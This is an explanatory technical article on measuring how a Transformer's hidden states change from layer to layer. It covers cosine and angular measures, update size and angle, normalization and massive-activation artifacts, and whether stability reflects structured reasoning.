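# Measuring how a Transformer's internal representations change from layer to layer, and whether stability is a sign of structured reasoning

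## What layer-to-layer stability is and the two ways of reading it

Nearly all current large language models are Transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the model's internal representation of every piece of the text. Researchers can measure how much these representations change from one layer to the next, and in many models the change is small over long stretches of the stack. Some researchers interpret this stability as a sign of structured reasoning, while others see it as a by-product of how the layers are connected.

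### The path of one token

A token is the unit of text a model works on, such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding, and passes that vector through the layers in order. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B, the open model that Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) studied in *Transformer Dynamics*, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states has 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state into a probability for every token that could come next.

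Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from the current token and the ones before it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works only on the current position, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains. Each sublayer computes a vector and adds it to the hidden state rather than replacing that state.

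Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out a layer of the common "pre-norm" design in four steps:

$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l))$$
$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$
$$m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(\hat{h}_l))$$
$$h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the hidden state that enters layer $l$, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the outputs of the two sublayers. Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. In a pre-norm model this rescaling affects only the copy that the sublayer takes as input; the original travels on unscaled. What the whole layer adds is its update:

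$$u_l = a_l + m_l = h_{l+1} - h_l$$

Since every layer only adds, a later state equals an earlier state plus all the updates in between. For any two depths $j < k$:

$$h_k = h_j + \sum_{l=j}^{k-1} u_l$$

Setting $j = 0$ gives the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named this running sum the residual stream and describes layers as reading from it and writing to it.

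The identity is exact, but it doesn't show whether layers use each other's updates or whether those updates persist. The model computes $u_{12}$ from $h_{12}$, which already contains $u_7$, so layer 12 may use what layer 7 added or ignore it, and the sum has the same form either way. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes information in the stream as "preserved and incrementally refined". Elhage and colleagues more carefully say that what a layer writes persists unless another layer deletes it, and they saw hints that some components delete information by writing the negative of what they read.

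Networks are built this way mostly because very deep ones are hard to train otherwise. One of the explanations that *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) reviews is that adding a block's input to its output makes it easy for the block to stay close to copying its input. So there was a reason to want adjacent layers to be similar well before anyone asked whether the similarity had to do with reasoning.

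The identity does not hold for every recent model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a stream widened into several parallel copies, which are mixed before each addition by a learned matrix whose rows and columns each sum to one. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) compares this design with Attention Residuals, in which each layer's input is a learned weighted average of the embedding and earlier outputs. Anyone measuring such a model has to work out again how much of the similarity between layers comes from the way they are connected. Most of the evidence on layer-to-layer change comes from Llama and Qwen models, which use the plain sum.

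### Three properties that go by the name of stability

Layer-to-layer stability means that representations at adjacent layers stay highly similar over a stretch of layers. Similarity is most often measured as the cosine of the angle between a token's hidden states at two consecutive layers, which is 1 when the two states point the same way. Two other properties have the same name, but this is the one in dispute.

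One is stability under rewording, for which *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) gives a separate formula. The paper's layerwise similarity compares a prompt's representations at layers $l$ and $l+1$, while its "representational stability" compares two wordings, such as "cat" and "a cat", at the same layer.

The other is recovery after a disturbance. Fernando and Guitchounts moved the hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B to arbitrary points on a two-dimensional summary of its usual range, then tracked how the remaining layers changed it. States displaced in the middle of the network tended to drift back toward the undisturbed path, but those displaced at the very start or just before the end often finished far from it. *Chaos in reason* (2026) studies the same kind of response in more detail, examining which sublayers amplify a small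 disturbance and which suppress it.

Evidence for one kind of stability doesn't establish another, as two toy cases show. If every layer's update is zero, adjacent-layer similarity is perfect. But a disturbance never fades, because each layer passes it on unchanged, and the representations of two wordings stay exactly as far apart as they started. If a network instead turns the state through a wide angle at every layer while pulling any displaced state back onto the same path, it recovers very well from disturbances even though its adjacent-layer similarity is very low.

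### Change across layers and change across words

A different confusion concerns the direction in which one follows the hidden states. A depth trajectory is the sequence of states of one token from the first layer to the last. A generation trajectory stays at one layer, or a set of layers, and follows the states as the model writes successive tokens. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, define the two kinds of change side by side. With $h_t^l$ for the state of token $t$ at layer $l$, they are

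$$\Delta_{\text{layer}} = \lVert h_t^l - h_t^{l-1} \rVert \qquad \Delta_{\text{time}} = \lVert h_t^l - h_{t-1}^l \rVert$$

Many papers are less explicit, and the phrase "reasoning trajectory" could mean a path through the layers or a path through the tokens. In *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026), it means one layer's states over the generated tokens. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) likewise follows the final layer from token to token. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) combines the two directions into a single path that runs through all the layer-to-layer changes of the first token, then those of the second, and so on to the end of the text. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) averages the states of all tokens in a reasoning step and follows that average through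 the layers, so its trajectory tracks a whole step rather than a single token.

The distinction matters because the residual connection links layer $l$ to layer $l+1$ for the same token, and no comparable connection links one token to the next. A new token starts from its own embedding and picks up information about its predecessors through attention. Similarity along depth may therefore result mostly from the residual connection, while similarity along generation must have another source, such as a topic shared by neighboring tokens. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) adds that the states of generated tokens differ in kind from those of a prompt, since the model computes them in a context that increasingly consists of its own output.

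Reasoning may also be spread across many tokens. Models trained to reason write out long stretches of working before they answer, and *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph et al., 2025) describes these written tokens as the only thing that carries state from one generation cycle to the next. If that's right, a ten-step derivation may run over hundreds of tokens, with each pass through the layers contributing a modest share. A single token's representation could then change very smoothly from layer to layer and still tell you very little about the derivation.

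### What a smooth depth trajectory might mean

The optimistic interpretation, here called the process reading, is that a smooth sequence of hidden states shows consistent multi-step processing. This is reasonable because if a question needs three intermediate results and the model has to find them all in one pass, the early results must stay somewhere that later layers can use them. A layer that scrambled the whole state would destroy the early results, whereas a layer that added one result and left the rest alone would produce the kind of gradual change that researchers observe.

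Damirchi and colleagues illustrate the idea with a plot in which correct answers follow smoother paths than incorrect ones. They acknowledge that the plot exaggerates the gap because its projection used the labels, and that their simple measures of speed and bending predicted correctness inconsistently across tasks. Zhao and colleagues give the clearest recent statement, reporting that factually wrong steps in medical reasoning show more volatility between layers than correct ones. They interpret this as "internal knowledge instability" and use it to decide when the model should look something up. Their measure divides the change at each layer by the net change over the whole stretch, so it detects detours. A trajectory could therefore count as volatile even if the similarity between adjacent layers stayed near 1 throughout.

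Smooth change from layer to layer does not by itself establish the process reading. Its defenders want to find structured processing, in which later layers use intermediate results produced by earlier layers. Csordás and colleagues pose an alternative in which a deep model may spread the same kind of work over more layers, each making a finer adjustment, which would also look smooth.

The skeptical interpretation, the copying reading, is that high similarity shows only that the residual connection copies its input. *Deja Vu* (2023), a paper on making models run faster, has an early version of this argument. In the OPT family of models, the cosine between a sublayer's input $X$ and the sum $X + F(X)$ was close to 1 because $X$ was much longer than the output $F(X)$. An update one fifth as long as the state, and at right angles to it, leaves a cosine of 0.98 no matter what the update contains.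 *Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) gives a reason for similarity to rise with depth. Each state is a running sum, so neighboring states share a part that keeps growing. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) collects findings that consecutive layers are nearly linear functions of one another and partly redundant, which is also roughly what one would expect if most of each layer's output is its input.

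Luo and colleagues study the updates instead of the states, since an update captures what a particular layer contributed. This helps, but *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) points out that the meaning of a change may depend on the state it starts from, and subtraction discards that state.

*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) takes the copying reading much further. It argues from the residual architecture that a very high similarity means the later layer contributes little, and it labels late layers with similarities above 95 percent "idle". That doesn't follow. If copying guarantees a high score, the score is a poor guide to what the layer does, so it can't establish either idleness or reasoning. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) proves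 that one can construct a Transformer in which a layer looks negligible by cosine similarity, yet removing it reduces accuracy from perfect to zero.

Reasoning could also show up as change. On this change reading, the layers worth watching are the ones where the state moves. Furuya and Tanimura compared correct and incorrect runs of a small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, and found that both kinds of change tended to be larger on the correct runs. The difference in layer-to-layer change was concentrated at a few depths. Pandey and colleagues report that multi-step reasoning prompts bend the depth trajectory more sharply than simple variations in wording do. Their evidence is weaker, because they tested three models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, ran no interventions, and included a figure whose caption refers to "mock data". They also measure bending as the angle between successive updates.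 Small updates can turn sharply while the state hardly moves, so more bending doesn't necessarily mean less layer-to-layer stability. *A note on interpreting internal dynamics*, an unsigned forum post with no data, describes the common intuition that stable means correct and objects that "turbulence" may be the model working something out.

### What each reading predicts

The three readings disagree about cases that researchers can check.

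| Case | Process reading | Copying reading | Change reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | Less stability than after training | High similarity from the start | More similarity than after training, at the layers that come to do the work |
| Harder problems | Orderly processing extends over more layers | Same profile, once prompts match in length and wording | Larger updates, or large updates at more layers |
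| Removed layers | Removing a layer from a stable stretch disrupts the layers that build on it | Similarity is a poor guide to the damage; if stable layers are idle, little damage | Most damage from removing layers with large updates |
| Wrong answers | More erratic trajectories | No difference between well-matched right and wrong answers | Less change, on problems that need reasoning |

An untrained model has random weights and therefore no learned reasoning, so it provides the most direct check on the copying reading. If its layers are as similar to each other as a trained model's, the level of similarity is not evidence of anything learned. Departures from that level could still be informative. For example, the copying reading could explain why the cosine is usually 0.98, while the process reading or the change reading explains why it falls to 0.93 on some inputs.

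The prediction about harder problems rests on an argument from Csordás and colleagues. A Transformer has no loop within a pass, so a layer can only use results from earlier layers. A model that composes sub-results in a single pass should therefore carry out later steps in later layers, and longer chains of steps should use more layers. This prediction is about structured processing more than smoothness, and it no longer applies if the model composes sub-results in the tokens it writes.

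Removing a layer tests whether the rest of the network depends on it. But the layers above then receive an input unlike any they received in training, so some of the drop in performance may come from that mismatch rather than from the loss of an intermediate result.

The process reading and the change reading contradict each other on wrong answers. The copying reading is also weakest here, because the model has the same residual connections whether its answer is right or wrong, so they can't by themselves explain a gap between the two. But wrong answers may also be longer, contain rarer words, or come from questions on different topics, and any of these differences could alter the hidden states and produce the gap. The gap persisted when Zhao and colleagues repeated their comparison among steps with similar token counts and line breaks, though they describe those two controls as coarse proxies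 for complexity.

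## Recording the hidden states without distorting the result

To check any of these predictions, researchers first have to record hidden states. They must decide where in the layer to record, whether to do so before or after normalization, and which tokens to use. Each decision can change a similarity score even though the model stays the same.

### Whole layers or sublayers

The usual tool is Transformers, an open-source library from Hugging Face. It can return a list named `hidden_states`, which Hugging Face's *Model outputs* describes as the embeddings followed by the output of each layer, so a 32-layer model gives 33 entries. Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs* explains that the library collects them with hooks, small functions that run whenever a chosen part of the model finishes. The hook for `hidden_states` is attached to the whole layer, so recording the attention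 or MLP output alone requires a separate hook on that sublayer.

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from corrupted inputs, records both the output of the whole layer and the attention output before it is added to the residual stream. The two aren't interchangeable, because the residual connection tends to make consecutive layer outputs similar but doesn't have this effect on attention outputs, which are only part of each layer's update.

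Recording the residual stream only after each full layer can miss changes that cancel within the layer. If attention adds (1, 0) and the MLP adds (−1, 0), the layer's net update is zero and adjacent-layer similarity is perfect. Csordás and colleagues avoid this by measuring the contributions of attention, the MLP and the full layer separately. Recording the stream after every sublayer also reveals these changes, but it splits each layer's update into two steps that are usually smaller, which by itself tends to raise the similarity between neighboring recordings.

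Recording a state after each attention sublayer also changes the numbering. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026), the best state for recovering sentence structure from GPT-2 is therefore number 16, although the model has only twelve layers.

### Before or after normalization

Because it is a running sum, the residual stream tends to get longer with depth, which *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) gives as the reason a model needs normalization. Most recent models use RMSNorm, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write without its learned part as

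$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, every normalized state has length 64. The formula doesn't affect the cosine between two states, since it changes only their lengths. But a real model also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which turns the vector, and each layer has its own scales. The older layer normalization turns it further by subtracting the average of the coordinates.

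Measuring a layer's update requires recording the raw states, because the difference between two normalized states isn't what the layer added. Normalizing also hides the growth in the states' length.

The library's list of hidden states can contain both raw and normalized states. A language model normalizes the residual stream once more after its last layer, just before predicting a token, and according to the documentation for version 5.10.2, some models return the last hidden state already normalized. In a change to the library merged in October 2025, the developer zucchini-nlp (2025) explained that language models replace the last stored state with the normalized one, while most vision models keep the raw one.

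In a language model, storing the last state after the final normalization can create a false drop in similarity at the end of the depth profile. Suppose the last layer adds nothing to the state (1, 1), and the final normalization has learned scales of 0.5 and 1.5. The stored state is then (0.5, 1.5), and its cosine similarity with the previous state is 0.89 instead of 1. Measures that depend on length can be distorted even more. If normalization shrinks a state from length 400 to 64, a layer that did nothing appears to have a relative update size of 0.84.

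A hook on the last layer returns its output before the final normalization. Applying that normalization to the output should reproduce the last entry in the library's list of hidden states, which is a quick way to confirm that the entry is normalized.

A different fault affected programs that ran one model in several threads at once. Cyrilvallez (2026), in *[core] Faster and thread-safe check_model_inputs implementation*, fixed it in February 2026 and described the outputs such programs had collected until then as "fully random". The library's developers had not added the fix to version 4 at that point.

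### Which tokens to record

The last token of the prompt is a natural place to record hidden states, because the model predicts the first token of its answer from that position. But a recording there covers only the forward pass before the model writes out any reasoning, which is a serious limitation for a model that reasons in text.

Researchers can cover more tokens by averaging, but the result can depend on whether they average before or after computing the metric. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) computes relative update size and the cosine between update and state, both for the final token and averaged over all prompt tokens. Pandey and colleagues average the states first and then take the cosine between layers. Suppose one token moves from (1, 1) to (1, −1) while another moves from (1, −1) to (1, 1). Each has turned by 90 degrees, so the average of their cosines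 is 0. Their average state is (1, 0) at both layers, so averaging the states first gives a cosine of 1.

Recording hidden states at prompt tokens lets the researcher control which tokens are compared. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) left out chat formatting and the start token so that each base model and the successors trained from it would receive the same tokens. Recording at generated tokens captures the hidden states while the model works on the problem, but differences in wording between right and wrong answers can affect the comparison.

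In teacher forcing, the model processes a finished answer in one pass instead of generating it. Because a token's hidden state in these models depends only on that token and earlier ones, the states match those the model would have had while generating the same answer, apart from rounding differences. If someone else wrote the answer, though, the states come from processing text the model might never have produced.

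### A few huge values

Some hidden states contain a few extremely large values. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, named these values massive activations and found that some were 100,000 times larger than other values. In LLaMA2-7B they appeared in two coordinates, at the first token and at the first period or newline, and their size hardly depended on the input. The same tokens are often attention sinks, which receive a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning.

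Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced these values from layer to layer. One or two early sublayers write them, the residual connection carries them forward, and a few late sublayers cancel them by writing the opposite values. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, the MLP of layer 7 writes them and the MLPs of layers 35 and 36 cancel them. The sublayers in between typically add values to those coordinates that are a hundred to a thousand times smaller. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that the values appear abruptly within one layer and that the affected states then keep nearly the same direction.

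A single very large coordinate can easily dominate the cosine similarity between layers. For example, a state might have 4,096 coordinates, all of size about 1 except for one of 1,000. If the next layer replaced every other coordinate with an unrelated value of similar size, the cosine would still be 0.996. At the layer where the large value first appears, the cosine would be about 0.06 even if nothing else changed. Similarity can therefore stay close to 1 across many layers while the large value persists, and drop sharply where it appears and disappears.

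Averaging over tokens doesn't remove the problem. In an average over ten otherwise unrelated tokens, a value of 1,000 at one token becomes 100, while the other coordinates shrink to about 0.3. Even if all the other coordinates were replaced, the cosine between the old and new averages would be 0.96. Pandey and colleagues average over every token of prompts that are 5 to 15 tokens long, and from the cosines they infer three phases of processing, which they call encoding, elaboration and output preparation. A massive activation at the first token would by itself produce a profile with three parts, and the final normalization could make the last drop in cosine larger. The phases may be real, but the analysis needs to be repeated without the first token and with the final state recorded before normalization.

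Leaving out the first token isn't always enough. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found the same coordinates spiking at positions 0, 20 and 21, so it is safer to identify affected tokens by the size of their activations. The paper counts a value as massive if its magnitude is more than 1,000 times the layer's median.

Less extreme outliers can also distort similarity. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) showed that one to five coordinates ("rogue dimensions") accounted for most of the variation in similarity between tokens, and that removing a single coordinate often changed which tokens looked alike. It recommends standardization, which subtracts each coordinate's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate dominates because of its scale.

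Papers differ on whether models need these outliers. *All Bark and No Bite* found that they didn't drive model behavior, whereas Sun, Chen and colleagues call massive activations indispensable. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that design changes can suppress them without making the model worse at language modeling. A researcher measuring similarity doesn't have to settle this, since leaving a coordinate out of the score doesn't remove it from the model.

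### Subtracting the average state

States at one layer often share a large common part, which raises cosine similarity even when no single coordinate is unusually large. Suppose the token-specific part of a state is (1, 0) at one layer and (0.1, 1) at the next. These vectors are nearly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.10. If every state at both layers also contains the offset (10, 10), the recorded states are (11, 10) and (10.1, 11), and their cosine is 0.996.

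Per-layer centering removes the offset by subtracting the average state $\mu^l$ at layer $l$ over many tokens from many inputs:

$$\tilde{h}_t^l = h_t^l - \mu^l$$

Centering also removes any movement shared by all tokens. If a layer adds the same vector to every token, the raw cosine may fall while the centered cosine stays at 1. A study of layer-to-layer stability has reason to report both, because the raw cosine measures how far the whole state turns and the centered cosine measures how much the differences between tokens change.

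Massive activations have to be removed before the average is computed. If one token in ten has a value of 1,000 in some coordinate and the others are near 0, the average there is about 100, and subtracting it creates a new shared offset of about −100 in every ordinary token.

Standardization needs similar care when the score is a cosine between layers. Dividing two layers by different sets of standard deviations can rotate a vector that hasn't changed, just as learned scales do. Tsatsos compared directions in a base model and its successors, and divided both by the base model's standard deviations to keep them in one coordinate system. Using one set of standard deviations also works for adjacent layers.

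### The jump between layers 16 and 17

*Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (Cheng, 2026) reports a jump that shows why these checks matter. Its model produces a whole solution at once by gradually removing noise from a compressed representation, which Cheng built from hidden states of the 36-layer model Qwen3-4B. To help choose layers, Cheng compared them by CKA, which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs.

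The comparison used 8,192 problems with teacher-forced answers. Cheng divided each answer into eight segments, averaged the layer's output over the tokens in each segment, and concatenated the eight averages into one vector per problem.

| Layers compared | CKA |
|---|---|
| 16 and 17 | 0.038 |
| 16 and 24 | 0.124 |
| 16 and 32 | 0.543 |
| 24 and 32 | 0.842 |

Cheng cites the sharp transition as a reason to keep layer 16. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 11.20 percent with layer 32 alone to 28.43 percent with layers 16, 24 and 32 combined. That supports using several layers, but it doesn't show that anything special happens at layer 17, because the comparison included no other set of three layers.

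Layer 17 more likely adds something very large to the model's representation of the problem than reorganizes it. The addition would still dominate at layer 24, and by layer 32 the older arrangement would be visible again alongside it. Later layers would have to largely undo a reorganization, because layer 16 is much more similar to layer 32 than to layer 17.

The numbers fit this account. Linear CKA, the version Cheng used, is the cosine between two tables, one per layer, that list how similar each pair of problems is. The four scores imply that a weighted sum of the tables for layers 16 and 24 would have a cosine of about 0.95 with the table for layer 32.

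What layer 17 adds must differ from problem to problem, because CKA subtracts averages and so ignores a constant offset. It must also vary far more than the layer 16 state does, or the part of the state copied from layer 16 would have kept the score high.

A massive activation is one possible cause, though not an obvious one. Sun, Canziani and colleagues place its onset at layer 7 in both Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, and Cheng's averages exclude the prompt, which contains the first token. A few extreme tokens within the answers could still be responsible. They would weigh more in short answers, where each stretch has few tokens, and so create the kind of difference between problems that CKA picks up. A rogue coordinate or a small group of unusual problems could also be the cause. Cheng drew the problems in two separate panels of 4,096, which makes a chance result less likely but doesn't rule out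 an artifact of the averaging, which was the same for both.

The easiest check is to compute the cosine similarity between layers 16 and 17 for each token. If it is high for nearly all tokens, a few outliers probably explain the low CKA, and listing the largest coordinates at both layers should identify them. Recomputing CKA with standardized coordinates, and then without the most extreme tokens and problems, would test this explanation. If CKA stays near 0.04 throughout, the change at layer 17 is widespread, and recording the layer's two sublayers separately would show whether attention or the MLP produces it.

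## Measuring the change in one token's vector from layer to layer

The most direct way to measure layer-to-layer change is to compare one token's hidden state before a layer, $h_l$, with its state after the layer, $h_{l+1}$. Researchers either score how similar the two states are or describe the update the layer adds. An exact formula links the two approaches and explains why neighboring states can look almost identical even when the update is substantial.

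### Comparing two states

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(h_l, h_{l+1}) = \frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+1}}{\lVert h_l \rVert \, \lVert h_{l+1} \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. To measure change instead, researchers subtract it from 1. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* averages this difference over every token in a sample of texts to score a whole layer. Layers that behave very differently can get the same score. A layer that turns one token's vector in a hundred by 90 degrees and leaves the rest unchanged scores 0.01, and so does a layer that turns every vector by 8 degrees.

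Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, use the angle itself. Their angular distance is

$$d(h_l, h_{l+1}) = \frac{1}{\pi} \arccos\left(\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+1}}{\lVert h_l \rVert \, \lVert h_{l+1} \rVert}\right)$$

which is 0 for states that point the same way, 0.5 at right angles and 1 for opposite states. They compute it at the last token of each text, because only that token's state depends on the whole text. They call the factor 1/π a convention and don't expect the choice between angular distance and cosine to matter much.

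Angular distance and 1 − cosine rank individual pairs of states identically, since the angle always rises when the cosine falls. But the choice between them affects how large a change looks, because doubling a small angle doubles the angular distance and roughly quadruples 1 − cosine. The names don't always make clear which measure is meant. For example, *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses "angular deviation" for 1 − cosine.

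Neither score measures length, so a state that doubles in length without changing direction counts as unchanged. Both scores also treat all directions alike, whether or not later layers use them. A one-degree turn could therefore affect the answer more than a thirty-degree turn, if the smaller turn carries the intermediate result that decides the answer and the larger one is in directions that later layers don't use.

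### Describing the update

Relative update size, ρ, is the length of an update divided by the length of the state it joins. The update angle, φ, is the angle between the two:

$$\rho_l = \frac{\lVert u_l \rVert}{\lVert h_l \rVert} \qquad \cos\varphi_l = \frac{u_l \cdot h_l}{\lVert u_l \rVert \, \lVert h_l \rVert}$$

For the MLP, Csordás and colleagues compute both quantities from $h_l + a_l$, the state after attention's update, because the MLP adds its output to that state. ρ alone doesn't distinguish an update that turns the state from one that only stretches it, and φ alone doesn't distinguish a large update from a tiny one.

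They also propose an interpretation of φ that assumes a model stores each feature of the text in its own direction, at right angles to all the others. Under this assumption, a cosine of zero between update and state means the layer wrote a new feature, a negative cosine means it erased an existing feature, and a positive cosine means it strengthened one.

Csordás and colleagues name two limits to this interpretation. Models probably store more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Also, if a layer writes something new while erasing or strengthening something old, the cosine doesn't show the new part separately. Suppose a layer removes a fifth of the state and adds a perpendicular vector as long as the part it removed. The cosine between update and state is −0.71, which looks like erasure, although the layer wrote as much as it erased.

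A value of zero can be misleading too. If the state is (1, 1), with one feature along each axis, an update of (0.3, −0.3) is at right angles to it. The layer has strengthened one existing feature and weakened the other, without writing a new one.

### How update size and angle determine the cosine

The cosine between neighboring states depends only on ρ and φ. To see why, take the length of the old state as 1, so that the update has length ρ. The update then consists of a part along the old state, ρ cos φ, and a part at right angles to it, ρ sin φ. After the addition, the new state extends 1 + ρ cos φ in the old direction and ρ sin φ sideways. These are the two short sides of a right triangle, and the new state is the long side, with length

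$$\sqrt{(1 + \rho\cos\varphi)^2 + (\rho\sin\varphi)^2} = \sqrt{1 + \rho^2 + 2\rho\cos\varphi}$$

The cosine of the angle between the old and new states is the side in the old direction divided by the long side:

$$\cos(h_l, h_{l+1}) = \frac{1 + \rho\cos\varphi}{\sqrt{1 + \rho^2 + 2\rho\cos\varphi}}$$

The blog post *The hidden graphs behind residual connections* treats a Transformer's layers as a network of the kind neuroscientists study. It derives the same formula by substituting the sum into the definition of the cosine. The formula is exact for any two vectors, whatever the model has learned.

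When ρ is small, the angle between the two states is about ρ sin φ. The cosine of a small angle $x$ is about $1 - x^2/2$, so

$$1 - \cos(h_l, h_{l+1}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\sin^2\varphi$$

He and colleagues reach an equivalent result for the change in a layer's output caused by pruning, which removes parts of a model. They find that the approximation works for most layers, but not the first and last.

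For an update 30 percent as long as the state, the numbers are:

| Update angle φ | Effect on the state | Exact cosine | Approximate cosine | Angular distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | Lengthens it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 60° | Lengthens and turns it | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.071 |
| 90° | Turns it | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.093 |
| 120° | Turns it, with part of the update working against it | 0.956 | 0.966 | 0.094 |
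| 180° | Shortens it | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whatever the update's angle, the cosine cannot fall below $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is 0.954 here. Any update of this size therefore gives a cosine between 0.954 and 1, whether it writes an unrelated feature or erases nearly a third of the state. An observed cosine sets a minimum for ρ but no maximum, because a layer can always add more along the existing direction without changing the cosine.

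Small updates are especially hard to see because the change in the cosine depends on the square of ρ. An update at right angles to the state lowers the cosine to 0.958 if it is 30 percent as long as the state, but only to 0.995 if it is 10 percent as long. On a plot that runs from 0 to 1, layers with 10 percent updates would look like a flat line at the top. Plotting ρ or the angle would make these updates visible, since both shrink in proportion to the update.

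An update in the state's existing direction doesn't change the cosine, even if it doubles the state's length. The doubling doesn't affect the next sublayer's input either, because that input is normalized. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, call this "layernorm blindness". But a layer that only lengthens the state can make later layers look more stable, because it reduces the size of their updates relative to the state. After a doubling, an update that would have had a ρ of 0.3 has a ρ of 0.15, and if it is at right angles to the state, the cosine is 0.989 instead of 0.958.

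The approximation also gives the same result for φ = 60° and φ = 120°, so it doesn't distinguish strengthening from erasing. The exact values differ slightly because the sideways part of an update turns the state less when the update also lengthens it. Since the cosine between neighboring states barely reflects whether an update strengthens or erases, the two kinds of plot in Csordás and colleagues may look so different for this reason. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine between neighboring states is often close to 1, while the cosine between update and state switches from mostly negative to positive around the middle of the network.

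They attribute the high cosines to anisotropy, which means that a model's states tend to point in a narrow range of directions. According to the formula, anisotropy can raise the cosine only indirectly. A large component shared by many tokens makes each state longer, so each update is smaller relative to the state. Centering removes that component.

At the other extreme, when an update is much longer than the old state, it dominates the sum, and the cosine between the old and new states approaches cos φ. The score then mostly measures the angle between the update and the old state. This happens at a layer that writes a massive activation.

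A small turn may still be important. The blog post describes layers in a mid-network plateau of high cosines as "not deciding much", but the formula doesn't imply this. He et al. removed single attention and MLP sublayers from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and compared each sublayer's output state with and without the removal. Removing a sublayer leaves only its input, so this compares neighboring states. The cosines stayed high except at the first and last layers. But when they converted the same pairs of states into next-token probabilities, the similarity fluctuated substantially.

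### Thirty layers with the same similarity

The formula also works for layers that aren't neighbors. For the first and last states, ρ and φ describe the sum of all the updates in between. That sum depends on how the updates line up, which the cosines between neighboring states don't measure.

If each of thirty layers adds an update with a ρ of 0.3, at right angles to the starting state and to all earlier updates, the cosine between each layer's input and output is 0.958. Each layer also multiplies the cosine with the starting state by 0.958, so after thirty layers that cosine is $0.958^{30}$, or about 0.27.

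Now suppose that odd-numbered layers add a vector perpendicular to the starting state and 30 percent as long, and even-numbered layers subtract the same vector. The cosine between neighboring states is again 0.958 at every layer, because the state moves back and forth between the same two positions. After thirty layers it is back where it started, so the cosine between the first and last states is 1.

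The last state can also point away from the first. If every update has a ρ of 0.3 and turns the state in the same direction within one plane, each layer turns it by 16.7 degrees. Thirty layers turn it by 501 degrees, or one full rotation plus 141 degrees, so the cosine between the first and last states is −0.78.

Even a much higher similarity between adjacent layers allows a large total change. A cosine of 0.999 corresponds to a turn of 2.6 degrees per layer, so thirty layers can turn the state by up to 77 degrees. The cosine between the first and last states could then be anywhere from about 0.23 to 1.

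*OrthoRank* (2025), which proposes speeding up models by choosing which tokens to process, shows a similar pattern in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. Neighboring layers have high cosine similarity, but the differences accumulate. By the final layer, the states of ordinary tokens have low cosine similarity with their states just after the layer where the attention sink appears. The sink token's state hardly changes direction over the same layers. Both kinds of token would seem stable if one compared only neighboring layers.

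The last state can have a low cosine with the first and still contain all of it. In the example where every update takes a new direction, the original vector remains intact, and the cosine falls to 0.27 only because the state has grown to 3.6 times its original length. A later layer could read the original vector, or any one of the updates, by projecting the state onto its direction. In the example where the state keeps rotating within one plane, the last state contains a large negative multiple of the original. Structured processing requires early results to remain available, so this difference matters more than the cosine.

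Comparing layers at several distances shows part of the change that comparing only neighboring layers misses. Gromov and colleagues measured the angular distance across blocks of 1 to 64 layers in Llama-2-70B. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, combine similarities at every distance into one number, using a sum in which the similarity of adjacent layers is only the first term. They mostly use CKA but report that cosine similarity gives a nearly identical profile. They measure states instead of updates to learn how many distinct states later computation receives.

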